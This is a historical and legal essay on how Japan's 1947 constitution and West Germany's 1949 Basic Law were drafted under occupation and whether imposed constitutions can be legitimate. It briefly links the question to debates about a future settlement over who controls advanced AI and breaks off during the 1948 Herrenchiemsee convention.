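# The Imposed Constitutions of Postwar Japan and West Germany as Precedents for Legitimate Imposition

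## What happened in Japan and West Germany, and what imposed and legitimate mean

Japan's constitution took effect in 1947 and West Germany's Basic Law in 1949, while foreign armies occupied both countries. The occupations ended in 1952 and 1955, but both constitutions are still in force more than seventy years later. The Basic Law now applies to reunited Germany, and most of the people who live under the two constitutions accept them.

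This is a puzzle for constitutional theory, which traces a constitution's authority to the people it governs. It has also made the two countries a standard example. The German constitutional lawyer Preuss (2006) recalls in *Perspectives on Post-Conflict Constitutionalism* that President George W. Bush pointed to postwar Germany to justify an interim constitution for Iraq. Saunders (2020), in *Constitutionalism as Postwar International Law*, argues that international lawyers draw on Germany and Japan to explain how outsiders can properly take part in making another people's constitution. The two cases also come up in arguments about an AI settlement, a lasting arrangement about who may build and control advanced AI and under what rules. One actor, or a few, might set those rules for everyone else, and Japan and West Germany seem to show that people can come to see an order they did not choose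 as rightful.

Japan surrendered in August 1945 and came under the authority of General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP, which also refers to his headquarters). In February 1946 his officers drafted a constitution in little more than a week. The Japanese parliament debated, altered and passed the text, the emperor promulgated it on 3 November 1946, and it took effect on 3 May 1947. It replaced the Meiji Constitution of 1889, under which the emperor was sovereign. Article 9 of the new constitution renounces war and bars Japan from maintaining armed forces. The occupation ended in April 1952.

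Germany surrendered in May 1945, and four powers divided it into zones. In July 1948 the United States, Britain and France proposed to the prime ministers of the West German states that the three western zones should have a constitution. The state parliaments chose delegates to an assembly called the Parliamentary Council, which wrote the Basic Law and proclaimed it on 23 May 1949. West Germany became largely sovereign in May 1955, and since 3 October 1990 the Basic Law has been the constitution of all Germany.

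### Constituent power

An imposed constitution is one whose making or main content an outside power decided. This looks like a contradiction because modern theory assigns constituent power, the authority to make a constitution, to the people. *Constituent Power* (Loughlin 2024) summarizes the theory as holding that a constitution binds because its drafters wrote it in the name of a people who count as its authors.

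The classic statement comes from the Abbé Sieyès, a pamphleteer of the French Revolution. *On Constituent Power* (Loughlin, 2017) sets out his argument that parliaments, ministers and courts are constituted powers, which hold delegated authority, and that no delegate can alter the terms of its own delegation. Only the nation can do that, because it existed before the constitution and is not subject to it. An occupying general has no authority under this theory, since he is not the nation and the nation has delegated nothing to him.

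Preuss gives another reason why imposing a constitution is awkward. If a people regard their ruler as an obstacle to their freedom, removing him liberates them, even if a neighbour's army does it. But a constitution works by self-binding. It restrains the majority through basic rights, the separation of powers and courts that can strike down laws. Citizens can see these restraints as a means to freedom only if they have put them on themselves, and the same restraints look like bondage when foreigners impose them. Preuss concludes that nobody can liberate a people by imposing a constitution on them, though he grants that popular constitution-making is the ideal and may not be the only possibility.

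This theory has weaknesses. Joseph de Maistre, a conservative critic of the French Revolution, pointed out that Sieyès let the people act only through representatives, so they were sovereign but could not exercise sovereignty. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that every legal order rests on a founding norm that lawyers can only presuppose, so who authorised it is a political question. Some recent theorists give the people a different role. *Populist constitutionalism and constituent power* argues that "the people" in a preamble identifies those whom the constitution is for, and that the constitution must then broadly serve their interests, whoever drafted it. Even the American constitution relies partly on a fiction. *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020) calls it authoritative because "we, its putative authors, take it to be."

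If popular authorship is partly a fiction everywhere, the drafting of Japan's constitution in Tokyo in 1946 differs less from the drafting of the U.S. Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 than it seems to. But unlike the Philadelphia delegates, the American officers in Tokyo were going to return home rather than live under the constitution they wrote.

### Legitimacy and endurance

People who call the Japanese and German constitutions legitimate may mean that the inhabitants believe in them, which is sociological legitimacy, or that the constitutions have a right to rule whether or not anyone believes in them, which is normative legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that the sociologist Max Weber used the word in the first sense, calling a regime legitimate if those who live under it have a certain faith in it. The American legal scholar Richard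 Fallon draws the same distinction but calls the second kind "moral" legitimacy. One can report that a population accepts its legal system without endorsing the system, as *Originalism and Legitimacy* notes, whereas to call it morally legitimate is to endorse it.

Through much of the 1930s, a large share of Germans regarded Hitler's government as rightful, but that belief did not give it the right to rule. By contrast, the Weimar constitution of 1919 came from an elected national assembly, so by the standard of constituent power it had as good a claim to legitimacy as any constitution could have. But too few Germans supported it, and by 1933 it had no practical force.

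Endurance, as distinct from legitimacy, is the number of years from a constitution's entry into force to its suspension or replacement. A constitution can last even if few people believe in it. Hungary's Soviet-style constitution of 1949 lasted forty years, including through a 1956 revolt that Soviet tanks put down. Once Moscow stopped supporting the regime, the Hungarian parliament rewrote nearly the whole text in 1989. The age of the Japanese and German constitutions therefore does not settle either question of legitimacy by itself. It is still stronger evidence than Hungary's forty years, because no foreign army was enforcing the Japanese and German constitutions for most of that time.

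*Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) takes existing work on how constitutions survive without an enforcer and applies it to occupied countries. A court can enforce a contract, but no one stands above the parties to a constitution, so it has to be self-enforcing. This means that every group strong enough to overturn it prefers to keep it. Even groups that do badly under the rules must expect to do worse by gambling on new ones. Ordinary citizens face a coordination problem. They would all gain if everyone resisted a government that broke the rules, but a person who resists alone may lose liberty or life. A written constitution helps by stating publicly what a government may not do. When a government breaks those limits, each citizen has some reason to expect that others will object too.

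On this reasoning, an occupation constitution, defined in the statistics as one adopted during a foreign occupation or within three years of its end, starts at a disadvantage. Occupiers and a few local politicians tend to write it behind closed doors, so citizens hardly know the text. National pride also works against it. While the foreign army enforces the rules, people at home have little reason to learn to enforce them themselves. Elkins and colleagues give the example of Cuba, whose 1902 constitution gave the United States the right to intervene if democratic institutions failed. Cuban factions stopped compromising, and each tried to bring in the United States on its own side.

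### Imposition as a matter of degree

Preuss writes that, by today's standard of self-determination, the Basic Law was "certainly imposed", since the Allies influenced its content and reserved the right to authorise it. Yet he also finds "imposition" the wrong word, because democratically elected Germans drafted it and nobody had to live under rules they rejected. These judgments conflict only if imposition is all or nothing. It is better to divide imposition into separate questions and ask each one about both Japan and West Germany.

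| Question | Japan | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there will be a new constitution? | SCAP | The three Western Allies, on terms that German politicians changed |
| Who writes it? | Mainly American officers, with Japanese changes | German delegates, under Allied conditions |
| Who can veto it? | SCAP; the Far Eastern Commission, a body of Allied governments in Washington, also claimed authority | The three Western military governors |
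| Who ratifies it? | The Japanese parliament, without a referendum | The state parliaments, all but Bavaria's in favour, without a referendum |
| Who can amend it later? | Two-thirds of each house of parliament, then a majority of voters | Two-thirds of each house of parliament, except for certain principles that nobody may amend |

The two cases differ most in who drafted the constitution, which is the main reason to call Japan's the more imposed of the two. They differ little on the veto. Both countries could amend their constitutions once the occupiers left. This matters a good deal for what the cases can prove, because a people who could change a text but do not are in a different position from a people who cannot. The thresholds for amendment are high, however, so leaving the text unchanged is weaker evidence of approval than a new vote for it would be.

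A constitution drafted by foreigners does not always have foreign content. Elkins and colleagues observe that the American drafters in Tokyo kept an emperor and gave Japan a parliamentary system, neither of which the United States had. They take this as a sign that MacArthur's team cared more about what would work in Japan than about exporting American institutions.

Tecimer's *Scholarship in “Plain English”* summarises a distinction between two practices of constitutional imposition, made in 2005 by Noah Feldman, an American law professor who advised on Iraq's interim constitution. In the older practice, which Feldman considers gone, the victor writes the other country's constitution. In the newer one, which he calls "imposed liberal constitutionalism", local people do the drafting and everyone professes a commitment to democratic self-determination, but outsiders press the drafters to include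 particular guarantees, such as equality for women or freedom of religion. Feldman gives Germany and Japan as examples of the older practice. Japan fits well, but West Germany, where local delegates did the drafting under pressure from foreign governments, looks in this respect more like an early case of the newer one.

Feldman's view of what makes either kind last, in *Imposed Constitutions and Established Religion* (2006), is close to the idea of self-enforcement. He argues that constitutional norms take hold when local elites adopt them out of self-interest, and that external pressure is "by definition temporary".

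### The law of occupation in 1945

The international law of the time appeared to forbid what the Allies later did. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Hague Convention IV* (1907), requires an occupier to restore public order "while respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country". Arai-Takahashi (2012) explains in *Preoccupied with occupation* that the rule exists because an occupier is a temporary custodian of territory and does not acquire sovereignty over it. Germany had tested the rule's limits in occupied Belgium during the First World War by separating the administration of Flanders from that of Wallonia, a much smaller change than replacing a whole constitution. After the war, Belgian courts held that the occupier's orders had been mere military commands without legal value.

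Lawyers found several ways around Article 43. One was to read its phrase "unless absolutely prevented" as an exception for necessity, because an occupier could hardly leave the Nazi race laws in place without endangering its own security. That argument justifies repealing old law better than it justifies writing new law. A bolder argument relied on *debellatio*, the doctrine that total defeat ends the old state's authority and lets the victor take it over. According to a text from the Nuremberg Military Tribunals reproduced by the Mazal Library, the Hague rules assume a war that is still undecided, in which the ousted government may yet return. By June 1945 Germany had no government left to return, and the four Allies declared that they had assumed supreme authority. Kelsen concluded that the German state had ceased to exist and that sovereignty had passed to the victors, so the Hague limits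 did not apply.

Most writers disagreed with him. Preuss reports the majority view that the German state survived but could not act for itself. *The Status of Occupied Germany Under International Law*, an early postwar article, finds that the situation fitted no recognised type of occupation. There was also an objection of principle, since if sovereignty belongs to a people, a foreign army cannot acquire it just because their government collapses. Arai-Takahashi describes how lawyers after the war came to see *debellatio* as irreconcilable with the self-determination that the United Nations Charter proclaims. The Geneva Conventions of August 1949, adopted less than three months after the Basic Law, made no exception for *debellatio*. The occupier of a country in Germany's position today would come under the Fourth Geneva Convention. In Arai-Takahashi's reading, that convention leaves more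 room for necessary legislation than the Hague rule did but no longer lets the victor treat the defeated state as extinct.

Even a sound legal title to rule would not have settled the question of constituent power. Discussing *debellatio* in 1844, the German jurist August Wilhelm Heffter allowed the victor's rule over the defeated people but called it "usurpatory" in the same passage. Preuss likewise argues that in 1948 the law did not stop the Allies from ruling Germany, but that they could not create a constituent power by decree.

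Japan needed no such doctrine, because its government survived and signed the Instrument of Surrender in September 1945. The occupation rested on this document, in which Japan accepted the terms that the United States, Britain and China had issued at Potsdam on 26 July. Point 10 of the Potsdam Declaration, in the U.S. Department of State's *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments* (1945), obliges the Japanese government to remove all obstacles to the revival and strengthening of democratic tendencies, and calls for freedom of speech, religion and thought. Point 12 provides for the occupying forces to leave once Japan has a "peacefully inclined and responsible government", established in accordance with the "freely expressed will of the Japanese people".

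By accepting these terms, the Japanese government gave the Americans a basis for reform that Germany's occupiers lacked. It accepted under threat, since the alternative in point 13 was "prompt and utter destruction". The terms were also in tension, because the Japanese people were to choose their government freely but the Allies had already settled what sort of government they were to choose. The Declaration does not mention a new constitution, so it left open whether Japan would need one and who would write it.

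## How Japan's constitution was written and adopted, 1945 to 1947

Within six weeks of the surrender, MacArthur had decided that Japan's constitution must change. On 11 October 1945 he met the new prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara, and told him that the coming reforms would "unquestionably involve a revision of the Constitution". *Constitutional Reform in Japan* (Ishizuka 2019) quotes the remark from the occupation's official report. MacArthur left the drafting to the Japanese government for nearly four months.

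### The Matsumoto draft

On 25 October Shidehara's cabinet set up a committee that worked in secret under Joji Matsumoto, a minister and former law professor. According to the National Diet Library, the library of Japan's parliament, the committee was at first told only to study constitutions and later took on revising Japan's.

The committee's advisers included the liberal scholar Tatsukichi Minobe, whom nationalists had driven out of the Diet in 1935 for teaching that the emperor was an organ of the state and did not stand above it. Minobe argued at first that Japan could become a democracy under the Meiji Constitution if lawyers interpreted it differently. Gluck (2019), in *Japan's Constitution Across Time and Space*, contrasts him with the Constitution Study Group, a private circle of leftists, scholars and lawyers who wanted a new constitution. Their draft of December 1945 made the people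 sovereign and limited the emperor to performing rituals. They gave it to the occupation authorities, who judged parts of it "democratic and acceptable". It was the first of twelve drafts that Japanese groups submitted.

Matsumoto wrote his own draft over the New Year holiday and reported on it to the emperor on 7 January. It changed little in the Meiji Constitution and kept the emperor sovereign. The National Diet Library's *Outline of the Matsumoto Draft* describes the emperor as "supreme and inviolable" instead of "sacred and inviolable". The draft also barred the government from dissolving the lower house twice for the same reason and required it to show emergency decrees to a committee of the Diet before issuing them.

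On 1 February 1946 the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* published a draft leaked from the committee. It was close to a version that the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries* describes as comparatively liberal by the committee's standards. It still opened by declaring Japan a monarchy and let the emperor exercise sovereignty, according to an English translation, the *Constitutional Investigation Committee Provisional Draft Published in the Mainichi Shimbun* (1946). The *Mainichi* called it too conservative, and other newspapers agreed. The next day Brigadier General Courtney Whitney, who headed SCAP's Government Section, told MacArthur that the public did not support the draft. According to the National Diet Library, he advised that SCAP should steer the Japanese before they formally submitted a draft it would have to reject, and should write a draft of its own.

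SCAP hurried partly because of the leak and partly because the Far Eastern Commission was due to start work on 26 February. Whitney's staff had met with the Commission's forerunner and learned that its members took a strong interest in the constitution. On 1 February, the day of the leak, Whitney sent MacArthur a legal opinion. As the National Diet Library's *Courtney Whitney's Memorandum Regarding Constitutional Reform* (2003) explains, he advised that SCAP had authority to revise the constitution as long as it acted before the Commission decided on a policy. SCAP expected harsher terms from the Commission, on which China and the Soviet Union had seats.

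Historians disagree about how far MacArthur had planned this. Ishizuka reports the suggestion of the American political scientist Robert Ward that MacArthur deliberately kept Washington's guidelines from the Japanese drafters so that they would produce something unacceptable and give him a pretext to step in. The guidelines, in a policy paper of 7 January reproduced by the National Diet Library (1946), ruled out keeping the imperial institution in its existing form and called for a constitution adopted in a way that would "express the free will of the Japanese people". Country Studies, an American reference series, takes the more generous view that neither MacArthur nor Washington meant to impose a system unilaterally and that both hoped Japan's leaders would reform on their own. Whitney's legal opinion fits Ward's suspicion a little better, because Whitney was working out MacArthur's powers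 before anyone could know how the public would react to the leaked draft, but it does not prove that MacArthur withheld the guidelines for this purpose.

### The SCAP draft

MacArthur gave his staff about a page of instructions. The National Diet Library's *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander* lists three "musts". The emperor would remain head of state, with dynastic succession, but would act only under the constitution and in response to the will of the people. Japan would renounce war, "even for preserving its own security", and would never have an army, navy or air force. The feudal system and the political privileges of the nobility would end. In the last line, MacArthur told the drafters to model the budget on the British system.

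Whitney assembled the Government Section on 4 February and ordered it to work in absolute secrecy and give the draft priority over all other work. Eight committees each drafted one subject, and a steering committee under Colonel Charles Kades, a lawyer, combined their texts. The first committee drafts came in on 7 February, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft*, and the finished document had 92 articles. MacArthur approved it by 12 February.

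Gluck counts twenty-eight people in the drafting group. None was a constitutional scholar, though several had law degrees and one had sat in the United States Congress. Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old civilian and the only woman in the group, drove around bombed-out Tokyo borrowing foreign constitutions, one or two from each library so that no librarian would guess what the group was doing. She drew on the Weimar, Soviet and Scandinavian texts to write the articles on women's rights, including the rule that marriage rests on mutual consent and the equal rights of husband and wife. Richard Poole, a 26-year-old naval ensign, wrote the clause that makes the emperor the symbol of the state. The group kept the chapter order of the Meiji Constitution and paid attention to the Constitution Study Group's draft, so some Japanese ideas entered the American draft.

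The drafters doubted that their work would last. Poole thought the task presumptuous and bet that the constitution would not last long after a peace treaty. Another drafter, Milton Esman, who had studied political science, was appalled that only Americans were writing it and predicted that it would not outlast the occupation.

An early version of the amendment clause, in the National Diet Library's *Original drafts of committee reports*, let three-quarters of the Diet amend most of the constitution and required a popular vote only for changes to one protected chapter. The final text required a popular vote on every amendment. Voters could therefore reject any later change, although they had never voted on the constitution itself.

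### The meeting of 13 February 1946

The cabinet knew nothing of this work. On 8 February Matsumoto sent SCAP an outline of his own draft, which the cabinet had not yet approved. He and the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida, expected to hear SCAP's comments on it on 13 February, when Whitney came to Yoshida's official residence. With Whitney were Kades and two other officers, whose account of the meeting is the National Diet Library's *Record of Events on 13 February 1946* (1946).

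Whitney opened by calling the Matsumoto draft "wholly unacceptable to the Supreme Commander". He handed over copies of the American draft and took his officers into the garden while the Japanese read it. When Yoshida's aide Jiro Shirasu joined them, Whitney remarked, six months after Hiroshima, "We are out here enjoying the warmth of atomic energy." Forty minutes after the meeting began, the Americans went back in and Whitney set out his terms.

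He told the ministers that MacArthur did not require them to adopt the draft, but was determined to put its principles before the Japanese people ahead of the coming election and would do so himself if the cabinet declined. MacArthur, he said, had protected the emperor against growing outside pressure for a war crimes investigation but was "not omnipotent", and accepting the constitution would make the emperor "practically unassailable". Acceptance would also bring the end of Allied control closer. He told the ministers that it was the conservatives' last chance to remain in power and their "only hope of survival".

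If the cabinet refused the GHQ draft, it therefore risked seeing the emperor tried for war crimes and losing power after a public appeal by MacArthur. Refusing would not have let it choose its own constitution, since SCAP could veto any alternative. Japan also depended on American economic aid, as Ishizuka points out. The American officers had no obvious reason to record their own threats so frankly, and Matsumoto kept his own notes. The National Diet Library's *Records of the Meeting when GHQ Draft was Presented to Japanese Government* (2003) finds no major differences between the two accounts of the discussion.

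The danger to the emperor was real, because some Allied governments wanted him tried. But MacArthur had decided to protect him before the constitution became an issue, and had cabled Washington on 25 January about exempting him from prosecution. Whitney was using as leverage something MacArthur already meant to do. The threat from the Far Eastern Commission looks weaker in hindsight, since the Commission never managed to override MacArthur, but the cabinet could not have known that in February 1946. When Shirasu wrote to Whitney that the draft was too drastic, Whitney replied on 16 February that outsiders might yet force a constitution on Japan for which "drastic" would be far too moderate a word.

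The cabinet accepted the draft in principle on 22 February, four days before the Commission began work. Accepting it felt to cabinet members "like swallowing boiling water", a phrase that Gluck repeats.

### What the Japanese side changed and what it could not

Whitney left some room for bargaining. At the meeting on 13 February, Matsumoto objected that a Diet with only one chamber was foreign to Japan's history and that one party would take it to one extreme and the next party to the other. Whitney answered that a second chamber had no purpose once the peerage was gone, but that MacArthur would consider any such point as long as the basic principles stayed. The finished constitution gave the Diet two chambers.

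Japanese officials turned the English draft into a Japanese bill, dated 2 March, and took it to SCAP two days later. Translation gave them a chance to soften the text, so the Americans had the Japanese version translated back into English and argued over the differences. The session ran through the night of 4 to 5 March. The Japanese side also removed a clause that gave the state ultimate ownership of all land and natural resources. The government published the result on 6 March as its own proposal.

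The Far Eastern Commission learned of the text after it had been written. The National Diet Library's *Draft Constitution* (1946) reproduces the Commission's letter of 20 March to the American secretary of state, James Byrnes. A diplomatic cable, *Legation in Washington to Department of External Affairs*, carries the Commission's demand to "pass upon the final draft" before the Diet approved it. The Commission did not issue its own principles for the constitution until 2 July, when the bill was already before the Diet.

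On 10 April the Japanese elected a new House of Representatives. Women voted for the first time, under a law of December 1945. Beer (1997), in *The Constitution of Japan, at the Founding and 50 Years Later*, calls the chamber the most representative public body in Japan's history up to then. MacArthur later wrote that he had wanted the election to serve as a plebiscite on the constitution. It was a poor substitute for one, because the draft had been public for only five weeks and people choose members of parliament for many reasons, particularly in a year of hunger. Voters could not support a candidate and reject the constitution on the same ballot.

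The government submitted the bill on 20 June as an amendment to the Meiji Constitution. The House of Representatives passed it by 421 votes to 8, according to Beer. The House of Peers also passed it, with further changes, although the new constitution abolished that chamber. *Japans House of Representatives Adopts Post War Constitution* (nuremberg.media, 2021) records that the lower house approved the final text on 7 October by 342 votes to 5. The constitution was promulgated on 3 November, the birthday of the Meiji emperor.

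The Diet added social rights to the draft, according to the historian Shoichi Koseki, whose work Sasaki (2018) summarises in *The Constitution Must Be Defended*. Article 25 gives everyone a right to "minimum standards of wholesome and cultured living". Koseki calls the process a "Japanization" of the American draft and regards the constitution as the joint work of the occupiers and Japanese who wanted democracy. Beer counts more than thirty major changes made by Japanese people, in the Diet and earlier, and concludes that the United States did not impose the constitution.

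According to the Japanese writer Takeshi Inoue, whom Ishizuka cites, SCAP had to approve every change the Diet made and never let the legislators depart from its basic principles. Beer goes too far in writing that the Diet debated and amended the text without American interference. The Far Eastern Commission also intervened, and the House of Peers added the rule that cabinet ministers must be civilians because the Commission wanted it.

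The Japanese side could not restore the emperor's sovereignty, keep the right to armed forces or drop the guarantees of individual rights, the matters on which the cabinet and SCAP had been furthest apart. Neither the people nor the Diet had much power over what the constitution contained. Minobe, by then a member of the Privy Council, the emperor's advisory body, pointed out during the council's review of the bill that this contradicted the preamble, which has "the Japanese people" establishing the constitution.

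### The origin of Article 9

Most of the constitution has an identifiable American or Japanese author, but the authorship of the renunciation of war is disputed. The dispute matters because this is the constitution's best-known clause. If a Japanese prime minister thought of it, the clause that conservatives most resent was Japanese in origin.

The earliest surviving text behind Article 9 is MacArthur's list of "musts", which the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries* names as the article's origin. Gluck also thinks the article "probably" came from MacArthur, with contributions from Kades and Whitney. But MacArthur later said that Prime Minister Shidehara had proposed renouncing war when they met privately in January 1946, before the Americans began drafting.

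No record made at that meeting settles the matter, and MacArthur had an interest in the account he gave. By the 1950s the United States wanted Japan to rearm, which gave him reason to share responsibility for having permanently disarmed it. Similar ideas were, however, already circulating in Japan. Koseki found private Japanese drafts that resembled the American one on disarmament as well as on human rights, and Japan was among the many governments that had renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. Shidehara may have spoken of renouncing war in general terms and MacArthur may have turned the thought into a constitutional ban, but the written evidence supports only MacArthur's part.

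Others then softened his version. Article 9 omits the words that gave up war even for Japan's own security. In the Diet, a committee under Hitoshi Ashida added a phrase to the second paragraph, so that Japan gives up armed forces "in order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph". Since the first paragraph renounces war as a means of settling international disputes, the addition made it possible to argue that Japan could keep forces for self-defence.

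### Public opinion and censorship in 1946

The cabinet accepted the constitution under threat, but the American legal scholar David Law (2013) argues in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution* that although MacArthur coerced Japan's leaders, he gave the public roughly what it wanted. Law calls this "agenda control" because MacArthur could not make the Japanese like a constitution, but he could decide which one came before them, and so bypassed an elite that would never have proposed it. The political theorist Douglas Lummis (2018) reaches a similar view in *We, the Japanese People*. He accepts that force produced the constitution and compares it to Magna Carta, which armed barons extracted from King John. Governments rarely give up power voluntarily, and in his account a brief alliance of SCAP and most of the Japanese people forced Japan's government to do so.

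Law's *Three Popular Misconceptions About the Japanese Constitution* cites opinion polls from before and after the constitution's adoption as showing support for reducing the emperor to a symbol, strengthening the Diet, abolishing or reforming the House of Peers and protecting individual rights. The American draft contained all of these reforms and the Matsumoto draft none. The best-known poll, which appeared in the *Mainichi* on 27 May 1946, asked 2,000 people about the main provisions of the government's published draft. Eighty-five per cent supported the emperor's new position, and 70 per cent thought the renunciation of war necessary, while 28 per cent did not. But the newspaper took its sample from the educated classes, so the poll is weak evidence of the views of farmers and factory workers, who made up most of the country.

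People also answered without knowing who had written the text. In the autumn of 1945 SCAP had ordered the Japanese government to end its censorship, but the occupation then ran its own through the Civil Censorship Detachment, which checked newspapers, books and broadcasts against a list of forbidden subjects. The list included any mention that censorship existed and any reference to SCAP's part in writing the new constitution, which forbids censorship in Article 21.

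Critics conclude that nobody could consent under these conditions. *Legislative Process*, an overview of the debate, notes that those who regard the constitution as forced on Japan doubt that either the public or the Diet really approved it, because SCAP limited speech. Sasaki, who supports the constitution, also doubts the Diet's approval, because the occupation ruled Japan through the Diet, which was not free to decide against the occupiers. Ward thought it hard to attach much importance to the votes, or to judge what the public really felt amid hunger, disorder and the absolute authority of a foreign army.

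The censors hid the fact that Americans had written the constitution and how the cabinet had come to accept it. But the public knew what it contained, since newspapers carried the articles from 6 March and the Diet debated them for months. A reader who preferred them to the Meiji Constitution had a real preference, even without knowing that Americans had chosen the words. That reader had still not agreed to let Americans choose them, and some readers would surely have judged the same articles differently had they known.

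The better evidence for Law's view predates the American draft. The Constitution Study Group proposed popular sovereignty in December 1945. The press attacked the leaked committee draft at the start of February, when SCAP had no draft of its own to promote, though editors knew they could criticise their own government more safely than the occupation. Whitney's threat to bypass the cabinet and appeal to the voters also supports Law's view, because it could frighten the ministers only if both sides expected the voters to prefer MacArthur's constitution.

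Agenda control is a limited defence, however, because whoever picks the proposal can pick any that people prefer to the status quo, even if they would like another better. In 1946 the status quo was the constitution under which Japan had fought and lost a ruinous war, so people would have preferred a great many texts to it. The public had no chance to compare SCAP's draft with the Constitution Study Group's, or to elect an assembly to write a different one. The evidence indicates that many Japanese, probably most, welcomed the main principles, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they chose this constitution.

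### The offer of a review

The Far Eastern Commission tried to remedy the same difficulty. On 17 October 1946 it decided unanimously that the Diet and the Commission should review the constitution between one and two years after it took effect. According to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan*, the members followed an American proposal not to announce the decision publicly until the constitution was in force, and the announcement came only in March 1948.

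In *Letter from Douglas MacArthur to Prime Minister dated 3 January 1947*, MacArthur (1947) had already told Yoshida, by then prime minister, that the Allies wanted "no future doubt" that the constitution expressed the free and considered will of the Japanese people. The people and the Diet could therefore re-examine it in the light of experience and amend it, and the Allies might also require a referendum. A cable to the War Department in Washington the same day reported that MacArthur had carried out its instruction.

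In a one-sentence reply, *Letter from Shigeru Yoshida to General MacArthur dated 6 January 1947*, Yoshida (1947) acknowledged MacArthur's letter and wrote that he had "carefully noted the contents". Law writes that the Japanese government turned down a referendum, and quotes Yoshida as explaining that public opinion was "diametrically opposed" to any revision. Law takes this as an admission by Yoshida, who disliked the constitution, that the people wanted to keep it.

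Yoshida had other reasons not to pursue a review. It would have given the Far Eastern Commission a second chance to influence the constitution, and several of its members would have treated the emperor more harshly than SCAP had. A referendum that approved the text would have deprived conservatives of the argument that Japan had never agreed to it. They could also expect more freedom to change the constitution after the occupation ended. The review period ran from May 1948 to May 1949, and the Diet let it pass without amending the constitution or putting it to a referendum.

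## How West Germany's Basic Law was written and adopted, 1948 to 1949

The Japanese government resisted a new constitution because it wanted to keep the old one. West Germany's politicians wanted democracy, but they hesitated because they feared that a constitution for the western half of the country would cut off the eastern half. They spent ten months bargaining with the occupiers, first over whether the document should be a constitution at all, and then over how strong the central government could be.

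### The Frankfurt Documents

Four-power government of Germany broke down in the spring of 1948. The Soviet Union walked out of the Allied Control Council in March and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in June. The United States and Britain decided to build a state out of the three western zones and persuaded a reluctant France to join them.

On 1 July the military governors, Lucius Clay for the United States, Brian Robertson for Britain and Pierre Koenig for France, met the premiers of the eleven West German states. *Die Frankfurter Dokumente* (Normative Orders, 2024) recounts that the governors gave the premiers three papers in Frankfurt's I.G. Farben building. Germans have called these papers the Frankfurt Documents ever since.

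Document I authorised the premiers to convene a constituent assembly by 1 September. The English text, in German History in Documents and Images' *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone*, sets three main conditions: the constitution had to be democratic, give the country a federal structure and guarantee individual rights. If the draft met these conditions, the governors would allow a referendum in each state, and the constitution would take effect once voters in two-thirds of the states had approved it. In Document II, the governors asked the premiers to reconsider the boundaries of their states. Document III listed the powers the Allies would keep, including foreign relations, reparations, disarmament and a veto on constitutional amendments.

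The three governments kept the conditions general partly because they disagreed with one another. *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution* (Birke, 1995) reports that they also wanted to avoid the impression of imposing a constitution. In May, however, they had agreed on a more exact list for the governors' own use, which the U.S. State Department's Office of the Historian later published as *Letter of Advice to Military Governors Regarding German Constitution*. The letter called for two chambers, one representing the states, and for independent judges who could review federal laws. Any emergency powers had to be subject to prompt review. The federal government would have only the powers listed in the constitution, and these could not include education or religious affairs. It could raise money for its own tasks but would leave the states to collect and spend other taxes. The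 Germans did not know about this letter when they started drafting.

### From constitution to Basic Law

The premiers met at Koblenz from 8 to 10 July and accepted the task but rejected its terms. Their reply, published by German History in Documents and Images as *The “Koblenz Decisions” of the West German Minister Presidents*, postponed a German constitution until "a solution for all of Germany" was possible and Germany had regained enough of its sovereignty. In the meantime, the state parliaments would elect a "Parliamentary Council" to write a "basic law" for the western zones, which the premiers would promulgate without a referendum.

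The premiers expected the Soviet Union to respond to a western state by creating an eastern one. Preuss adds that they and the Americans also had different ideas of what makes a nation. The Americans thought a group of people became a nation by agreeing on a constitution, so they saw nothing wrong with inviting the West Germans to do so. To the premiers, the German people already existed across all four zones, and the invitation amounted to telling part of that people to secede. Many of the premiers had returned from exile or survived Nazi prisons, so the Allies could hardly blame their reluctance on hostility to democracy.

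According to an American telegram of 9 July 1948 in the Office of the Historian's collection, the Social Democrats (SPD) were reluctant more because of the conflict over sovereignty than because they feared a divided Germany. The party wanted the Allies to define their own powers in an occupation statute before any Germans worked on a constitution.

The premiers had also misjudged how much they could negotiate. Koenig had told them that nobody would insist on the exact terms, but Clay then told them otherwise. In *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary*, Robert Murphy reported assuring two premiers that the Americans wanted to "avoid impression of imposition". The State Department was more flexible than Clay. In the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the United States Political Adviser for Germany*, it welcomed the premiers' initiative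 and preferred a popular vote, but would accept approval by the state parliaments.

The two sides met again on 26 July. *U.S. Delegation Minutes of the Meeting between the Western Military Governors*, published by German History in Documents and Images, records the German case against a referendum. Karl Arnold, premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, predicted that the Communists would present the Basic Law as an Allied law and turn the campaign into a vote against the occupiers. Rejection in just over a third of the states would defeat it. Max Brauer, the mayor of Hamburg, said openly that this was a matter of "political and psychological tactics". The western states had refused to hold a Communist-inspired popular petition and did not want to give the Communists a referendum now.

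The governors accepted the name "Basic Law". The premiers gave way on the referendum, saying they would hold one if that was necessary to get started, and the governors promised to pass on their objections. Arnold's argument is somewhat self-defeating, because he kept the Basic Law from a popular vote partly for fear that voters would reject it. Anyone who later called it an Allied product could point out that the population had never approved it.

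### Herrenchiemsee and the lessons of Weimar

The premiers appointed a committee of constitutional lawyers, officials and politicians, which met from 10 to 23 August 1948 on Herrenchiemsee, an island in a Bavarian lake. The members produced a complete draft of 149 articles, with alternatives where they disagreed, above all on the second chamber. They declared in the first article that the state exists for the sake of human beings and not the other way round.

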